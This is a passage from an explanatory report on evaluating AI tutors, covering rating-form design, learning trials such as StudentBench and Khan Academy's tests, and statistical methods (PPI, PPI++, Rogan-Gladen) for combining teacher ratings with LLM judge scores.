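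Forcing raters to choose one answer can greatly change the results. Suppose 100 teachers consider whether a hint gives away too much. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, thirty think only "no" is, and forty would accept either. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", 30% of the answers will be "yes" if those forty all choose "no", and 70% if they all choose "yes", even though the teachers' opinions of the hint are the same. If an LLM judge's criteria also allow either answer but it picks the one those forty teachers didn't, it will appear to disagree with most teachers.

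Guerdan and colleagues express this as

*O* = *F*(*E*θ)

where θ is the share of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each possible set of answers, here "only yes", "only no" or "either". *E* represents mistakes, *F* represents how raters pick one answer from a set, and *O* is the share of each answer that the developer sees. In the example, with no mistakes, the share of "yes" answers is 0.3 + 0.4*f*, where *f* is the chance that an undecided teacher chooses "yes". The developer sees only the total and can't work out the parts. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without mistakes, θ can be recovered from *O* only if the form has an option for every possible set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "either is reasonable".

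One study illustrated the problem with people's ratings of toxic online comments, which five models from 2024 or earlier also rated. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody knew how many people in that group would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was always the choice if the judge was selected for matching the most common human answer most often. If nobody in the combined group would have accepted "toxic", Sonnet made the same decision as the human raters about whether to block a comment 61% of the time, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If 30% of the group would have accepted it, the figures were 55% for Sonnet and 84% for Mistral Small. The 30% is an assumption, so the study doesn't show which judge was better, but it does show that the answer can depend on an option missing from the rating form.

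In simulations by the same researchers, a complete form with one rating per item selected judges about as well as an incomplete form with three. A developer of a tutor can therefore gain a lot from adding the option "a reasonable teacher could say either" to the rating form. If most teachers choose that option for a reply, neither verdict from the judge should count as an error.

### Do ratings predict what students learn?

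Two teachers who prefer different hints may be making different predictions about which one will help the pupil solve the next equation alone. Testing the pupil can show whose prediction is right, which further ratings can't do. The test has to come after the help has ended, because a pupil can do well with a tutor's help and learn little. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bastani and others in which AI help without safeguards improved students' maths practice but lowered their later unaided performance.

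*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on LLM tutors, found that evaluations of teaching quality were common. There was much less evidence on learning gains, and least on whether students remembered the material later or could apply it elsewhere.

*StudentBench* has both ratings and learning gains for many of the same AI tutors. In summer 2026, 2,383 adults, mostly college-age students, took a 27-question practice GRE test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor, or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. The researchers assigned them at random, with 13 AI tutors in each section of the test. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers. They gained 0.6 points less on average than students with human tutors. The 90% interval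 for this difference ran from −2.2 to +1.0, well within the 4.1-point limit the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent.

Separately, 51 expert tutors compared AI-written lesson plans and practice problems in pairs. The researchers also used six fixed rules to check the transcripts for teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain. Anthropic's models, especially Opus, did well on all three measures. But some models that did poorly on these measures still produced gains equivalent to those from human tutoring.

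This doesn't show that ratings of tutoring are useless. The experts rated plans and problems, not the conversations where much of the teaching happened. The transcript rules recorded only whether a behaviour occurred at least once, which favours long conversations. The videos group also did no practice questions, so much of the gain could have come from practice, however good the tutor's explanations were.

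The estimates of each tutor's gains are also imprecise. Each of the 12 AI models or settings that the researchers tested in both sections had about 165 sessions. Given how much students' gains varied, the difference in gains between any two has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, more than half of the average benefit over watching videos. If better-rated tutors taught slightly more, the study could easily have missed it.

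Students did dispute fewer answers from the tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Reply speed may also matter, and ratings of text would miss it. In the maths section, faster replies went with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. The pattern did not reach significance in the verbal section, and the researchers did not vary speed experimentally, so speed may not be a cause.

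*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found little connection between a model's labels and students' later exam scores. GPT-4o-mini labelled 14,637 replies that the same model had given to 203 students on an American university course. The labels ranged from no real help to a complete solution. Students' earlier marks and the kinds of requests they had made explained 12% to 30% of the variation in scores on three exams taken without AI. Adding the average amount of help in the replies explained only one or two percentage points more, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

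The labels were unlikely to predict much. More than 95% of replies fell into the top two levels, explanations and complete solutions, and GPT-4o-mini often confused the two. In a check of 300 replies, it labelled 57 complete solutions as explanations. The labels also measured how much help a reply gave rather than how good it was, and a full explanation can be clear or confusing. Neither this study nor *StudentBench* links the rated quality of tutoring replies to later test scores, which is the evidence a developer would most want.

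A Cambridge study announced in December 2026 is less directly relevant to the question. According to 东方财富网's Chinese news report *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, one-to-one help from a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features off. The students worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds and rated their own effort and stress. The researchers analysed answers from 149 students. The AI tutor may have helped students keep trying, but it was worse than a teacher at helping them master difficult problems, so a tool can do well on effort and less well on mastery. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes the AI teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than human tuition.

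According to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), the tool also struggled to give high-quality feedback. Weaker feedback accompanied weaker results, as one would expect if feedback quality matters. But comparing one AI tool with teachers can't show that the feedback caused the difference, since teachers differ from AI tutors in many other ways.

### What a learning trial can settle

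A trial can test the factual part of a dispute about teaching. A developer could take pupils who make the same algebra mistake, randomly give half of them a corrected line and the other half a question about the bracket, then test everyone a week later without help. If the second group did better, the teacher who rejected the corrected line would have been right about learning. People would still have to judge how much extra frustration the better scores justified.

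Trials can also test a whole rating system. If a judge and teachers both prefer one version of a tutor, the developer can randomly assign students to that version or another and see whether students learn more from the preferred version. If gains vary as much as they did in *StudentBench*, the trial would need about 470 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for students' scores on the first test.

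A trial's result applies to the tool, students and test in that trial. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In one, a little AI maths practice seemed to help struggling middle-school pupils. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. By the time Northcutt and colleagues published their study in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models that it had not tested. The study also did not measure whether the gains lasted.

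A gain also doesn't show which quality of the tutor produced it. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* points out this limitation in earlier comparisons of human and computer tutors. A rating can predict results even when its label is wrong. Thomas and colleagues note that confusion and frustration often occur together, so a judge that labels frustrated students as confused might still predict low scores. A developer who acted on that label would add explanations when the students needed encouragement.

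Learning trials are least useful for detecting rare failures. Suppose a tutor teaches a false rule in one reply out of 1,000, each pupil reads 50 replies, and seeing the false rule lowers a pupil's test score by 10 points. About 5% of pupils would see it, so the average score would fall by half a point. Detecting that drop would take about 17,000 pupils per version, while a teacher who read the reply could spot the mistake at once. A maths test would also fail to detect a reply that humiliated a pupil or ignored a sign of distress, unless the harm affected the pupil's score.

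## How can human ratings and judge scores be combined over time?

A developer can't run a learning trial for every release, so most decisions between trials depend on teachers' ratings and the judge's scores. Teachers can rate only a few hundred replies, which makes their average rating imprecise. The judge can score every reply, but it may make the same kind of mistake each time.

Suppose the algebra tutor has now given 10,000 replies, and the developer wants to know what share of them the teacher would accept. The judge accepts 88% of the 10,000. The 200 replies in the earlier example are a random sample of them, and in that sample the teacher accepted 75% and the judge accepted 90%.

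### Subtracting the judge's error

On the 200 rated replies, the judge's pass rate was 15 points too high. Subtracting that from its pass rate on all the replies gives the difference estimate:

0.88 − 0.15 = 0.73

To find the margin of error, count each verdict as 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and subtract the teacher's verdict from the judge's. The result is +1 for 35 replies, −1 for 5 and 0 for the other 160. These differences have a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.20 − 0.15² = 0.1775. The judge's verdicts on the 10,000 replies have a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. The standard error is therefore

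√(0.1056 / 10,000 + 0.1775 / 200) = 0.030

and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 79%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 rated replies, so having the judge score a million replies would barely narrow the interval.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out its precision for LLM judges.

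PPI hardly helps in this example. The teacher's 200 ratings alone give an estimate of 75% with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.0 with PPI. The judge's 10,000 verdicts add about as much precision as nine more teacher ratings would. The judge is so weak that the variance of its error across replies (0.1775) is almost as large as that of the teacher's verdicts (0.1875).

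A refinement called PPI++ gives a weak judge less weight. For accept-or-reject verdicts, Chen and colleagues show that in large samples it is equivalent to a simple calculation. The teacher accepted 145 of the 180 replies that the judge accepted and 5 of the 20 that it rejected. Applying those rates to all 10,000 replies gives

0.88 × 145/180 + 0.12 × 5/20 = 0.74

with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The judge is now worth some 30 extra teacher ratings.

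### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older method starts from how often the judge makes each type of mistake. Let θ be the share of replies that the teacher would accept, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of those that the judge also accepts, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of bad replies that it rejects. The judge's pass rate *p* then combines good replies that it accepts and bad ones that it misses:

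*p* = θ*q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

In the example, *q*<sub>1</sub> = 145/150 = 0.967 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 15/50 = 0.30, so θ = 0.18 / 0.267 = 67.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

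The estimate is unstable because the judge rarely detects failures. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad replies equally often. Here it is 0.267, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the judge's pass rate by 3.75. The judge accepted 90% of the sample and 88% of all replies. That gap could easily be chance, but it changes the estimate by 7.5 percentage points.

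The detection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 bad replies. The estimate would have been 58% if the judge had caught 12 of them instead of 15, and 73% if it had caught 18.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 88% | 0.3 | 87% to 89% |
| 200 teacher ratings alone | 75% | 3.1 | 69% to 81% |
| Difference estimate (PPI) | 73% | 3.0 | 67% to 79% |
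| PPI++ | 74% | 2.8 | 68% to 79% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 67.5% | 8.8 | 50% to 85% |

The uncorrected judge has by far the narrowest interval despite having the worst estimate, because the interval reflects only random error. The developer would do better to use the teacher's ratings alone than to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the judge's scores.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on comparisons of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes on a random tenth of them. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But each test used only 41 to 49 human votes. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges don't seem to have added any precision.

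Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan-Gladen estimator beats human ratings alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, or 88% if people accept three-quarters of replies. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

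### Why each version needs its own ratings

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen stays accurate when the share of bad replies changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. PPI, by contrast, requires the rated replies to be a random sample of the output being scored. A developer might therefore want to measure the error rates once and reuse them for every version of a tutor.

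The four versions of the algebra tutor show the risk. The last two columns correct each version's score using the ratings of all 200 replies together:

| Version | Teacher accepts | Judge accepts | Judge minus 15 points | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 96% | 81% | 97.5% |
| X | 80% | 92% | 77% | 82.5% |
| Y | 70% | 88% | 73% | 67.5% |
| Z | 60% | 84% | 69% | 52.5% |

The true gap between W and Z is 30 points. Subtracting 15 points from every score leaves it at 12, because the judge is much more lenient towards Z than towards W. Rogan-Gladen widens it to 45, because the judge's detection rate also differs between versions. Both methods rank the two versions correctly here, but that isn't guaranteed.

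*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where judge scores reversed the order of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true difference.

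Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim if *J* is low or differs between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another method, which includes the judge's error rates in the estimate. These rates can vary between kinds of output, but the developer would still need some evidence of how the judge performs on each kind.

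### How many teacher ratings can a judge save?

A better judge would help more, but only up to a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider every unbiased method of combining a random sample of human verdicts with any number of a judge's verdicts. They prove that none can multiply the effective number of human ratings by more than

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

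where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example *ρ* is 0.38, so the limit is 1.17. Even with unlimited judge scores, 200 teacher ratings can't be worth more than about 235. For a judge that rejects 80% of bad replies and accepts 90% of good ones, they could be worth up to about 370.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge can at most double the effective number of human ratings. This limit holds if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than people accept the output. The example doesn't meet that condition, because the judge agrees with the teacher on 80% of replies and she accepts only 75%. An evaluation of a very good tutor might meet it. If teachers accept 95% of the tutor's replies, the limit applies to any judge that agrees with them on between 50% and 95% of replies.

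A judge can agree with teachers on most replies without reducing the number of teacher ratings needed. Suppose teachers accept 95% of replies and a judge rejects 5% at random. The judge and teachers agree on 90.5% of replies and have the same pass rate, but the judge's verdicts contain no information about which replies are bad.

In tests on general benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that adding scores from judges such as GPT-4 usually helped less than doubling the number of human ratings would. The main exception was when strong models judged a much weaker one. These judges are old, but the same formula applies to newer ones, which can save more human ratings only if their verdicts correlate more closely with people's.

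Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Criteria that already contain an expert's diagnosis, like TutorBench's, might meet one of these conditions, but ratings of whether a hint will help a particular pupil probably meet neither.

These limits apply to estimating an average. A judge can save much more of a teacher's time by choosing which replies she reads.

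### Which replies should people read?

A person should review some replies whatever score the judge gives them, such as replies to a pupil who shows signs of distress or replies about a topic where the tutor has taught a false rule before. A simple keyword filter can pick out many of these, so selecting them doesn't have to depend on the judge.

People should also read replies on which the judge is uncertain, for example when repeated runs give different verdicts. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a more elaborate method. GPT-5.2 matched 68% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers, and the method used its verdicts only where a separate classifier predicted that it was likely to agree with people. A developer could use a similar classifier and send teachers the replies where agreement is less likely.

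Leaving out the replies the judge is uncertain about would bias the pass rate. Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 replies, and teachers would accept 80% of those but only 55% of the other 2,000. The true pass rate is 75%, but a report on the confident verdicts alone would show 80% even if all those verdicts matched the teachers'. Dorner and colleagues warn of this bias when a judge may decline to answer. The average therefore has to include teachers' ratings of the uncertain cases, weighted by how many replies they represent.

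The judge will also be confidently wrong about some replies, so teachers need to read a random share of those it accepts. In the example, the judge rejects 1,200 of the 10,000 replies. If teachers read only those, they will find about 900 bad ones, and the judge will look quite good. If they also read a random 200 of the 8,800 accepted replies, they can estimate that the judge missed about 1,700 bad ones.

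A random check of this size is weak evidence about rare failures. If teachers find no dangerous reply among the 200, the 8,800 could still contain up to about 130. The reviewers also shouldn't know which replies the judge flagged, for the same reason that raters shouldn't see its scores.

Most formulas for combining human and judge ratings assume that the developer fixed the sampling rule in advance. Sending teachers more replies on topics where last week's check found problems breaks this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) discusses newer methods for ratings collected in response to earlier results. A simpler solution is to estimate the pass rate from a small random sample and analyse the targeted replies separately.

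### When to repeat the check

At MagicSchool, a vendor's model upgrade changed one judge's pass rate drastically in a day. A developer therefore needs to recheck the judge after any change that could affect its errors, but doesn't always need new teacher ratings:

| What changed | Can the developer reuse old ratings? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Yes, if the tutor and its users are the same | Run the new judge on the replies that teachers have already rated |
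| Judge's prompt | Yes, if the developer didn't use those ratings to write it | Run the new prompt on the same replies |
| Meaning of the rubric | No | Have teachers rate replies with the new rubric |
| Tutor | No, because its replies have changed | Have teachers rate a random sample of new replies |
| Student population | Not for the new group | Have teachers rate a random sample of replies to that group |

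The developer can catch unannounced vendor updates to the judge by saving 200 rated replies and having the judge rescore them every week. If the judge's pass rate falls on new replies but not on the saved ones, the cause is probably the tutor or its users. If it falls on both, the judge has probably changed. The saved replies need replacing when the tutor changes a lot, because the judge could remain accurate on old replies but be inaccurate on new ones.

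Teachers should also rate a small sample of new replies each week. With 50 ratings, the weekly estimate of the judge's level difference has a standard error of about 6 points, and pooling four weeks of ratings reduces this to about 3. One week's ratings can reliably show a change from the four-week average only if it exceeds about 13 points. Weekly samples of this size can therefore detect a sudden failure, but detecting gradual drift takes months.

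### No More Marking's 90:10 scheme

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, already combines large numbers of AI and human judgements. It uses comparative judgement, a form of pairwise comparison in which software turns thousands of choices into one scale. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers 10%.

No More Marking's own account of the results, *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, doesn't name the model. One assessment included about 70,000 pupils' pieces from 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 judgements, and the AI agreed with 83% of them, which the company describes as similar to the usual agreement between teachers. Half of the disagreements were by 15 points or less on a scale from about 300 to 700, and 324 were by more than 80 points. The company says all the really big disagreements so far have been human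 errors, including the largest, in which a teacher undervalued a good piece in hard-to-read handwriting.

The scheme only partly carries over to AI tutors. Two essays on the same task are easy to compare, but tutor replies to different pupils usually aren't. Comparative judgement could help a developer choose between two versions of a tutor that have answered the same pupil. It wouldn't show whether either reply was good enough to use, because one can be better than the other even when both are bad. Each essay's place on the scale also depends on several judgements, so some errors cancel out, whereas a pupil may see a tutor's reply after one check or none.

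Averaging AI and human verdicts in a 90:10 ratio is also a poor choice, because it keeps most of the judge's leniency. In the algebra example, it would give 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 75% ≈ 87%. PPI instead uses the teachers' ratings to measure and remove that leniency. Its precision depends on how many replies teachers rate, not on their share of the total. The 10% share that gives No More Marking a very large sample would give a developer with 200 replies only 20 replies rated by teachers.

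### Khan Academy's conversation judge

Khan Academy, an American non-profit, uses an LLM judge to monitor conversations with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The judge rates the student's engagement, not the tutor's replies. Students count as passive if they guess or give one-word answers, active if they follow the tutor's steps, and constructive if they explain ideas or ask specific questions.

*Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes how Khan Academy researchers validated an LLM judge. Two experts labelled about 100 conversations, discussed their disagreements and refined the rubric until they agreed well. The researchers then turned the rubric into a prompt for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and revised the prompt until the model's labels matched the experts' well enough.

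| Label | Alpha between two experts (107 conversations) | Alpha between one expert and the judge (344 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.755 | 0.796 |
| Active | 0.667 | 0.688 |
| Constructive | 0.754 | 0.796 |

Weatherholtz and colleagues conclude that the judge performed about as well as the experts, if not slightly better. That conclusion is a little generous because the two columns cover different numbers of conversations, the paper doesn't describe a held-out set, and the researchers chose the experts' first conversations for variety, not at random.

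The choice of sample matters most for the constructive label. It applied to about a fifth of the 344 conversations, but the judge gave it to only 0.7% of live conversations. If the judge wrongly gave the label to 0.3% of the live conversations that weren't constructive, which the published agreement figures don't rule out, over 40% of its constructive labels would be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the labels relate to learning. Weatherholtz and colleagues compared conversations by the same students and adjusted for the skill being practised. Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to answer the next question on that skill correctly after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. But the researchers didn't assign engagement at random, and students used the tutor again on about two-thirds of the next questions,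 so some of the gain may have come from further help.

Khan Academy now uses the judge to test changes to Khanmigo. *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI*, a report by GrowthBook, whose software runs the tests, says the judge scores about 20% of conversations each night. Khan Academy describes about 20 tests between October 2025 and April 2026, covering more than 15 million conversations and each comparing a new version with the existing one. The team's rule was to release a change if it was more than 95% likely to be an improvement and did not worsen other measures, such as maths errors. The team also released one change that had no significant effect on students' next answers, because the change did no harm and made replies slightly faster.

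A second LLM judge provides one of the measures that a change must not harm. It checks whether the tutor gives away the answer before the student submits one. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) says where to find the prompts for both judges, so other developers can test them on their own data.

The average gap between judge scores and human ratings might change between versions of the tutor if an update affects how students write. For example, if a new version asks for longer answers, the judge might rate students as more engaged even if they aren't thinking more.

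Khan Academy also measures how often students get the next question right without help, which doesn't depend on a judge. Giving Khanmigo a summary of each student's recent work raised that rate by 3.4% across 608,000 conversations. Giving it a plain-text record of the past day's conversations on the same skill raised engagement by 5.09%, but that result relies on the judge. In its account, Khan Academy doesn't mention a new comparison with human raters after these changes. Having experts label a few hundred recent conversations, chosen at random from each version, would show whether the judge still agrees with them and whether it makes the same errors on both versions.
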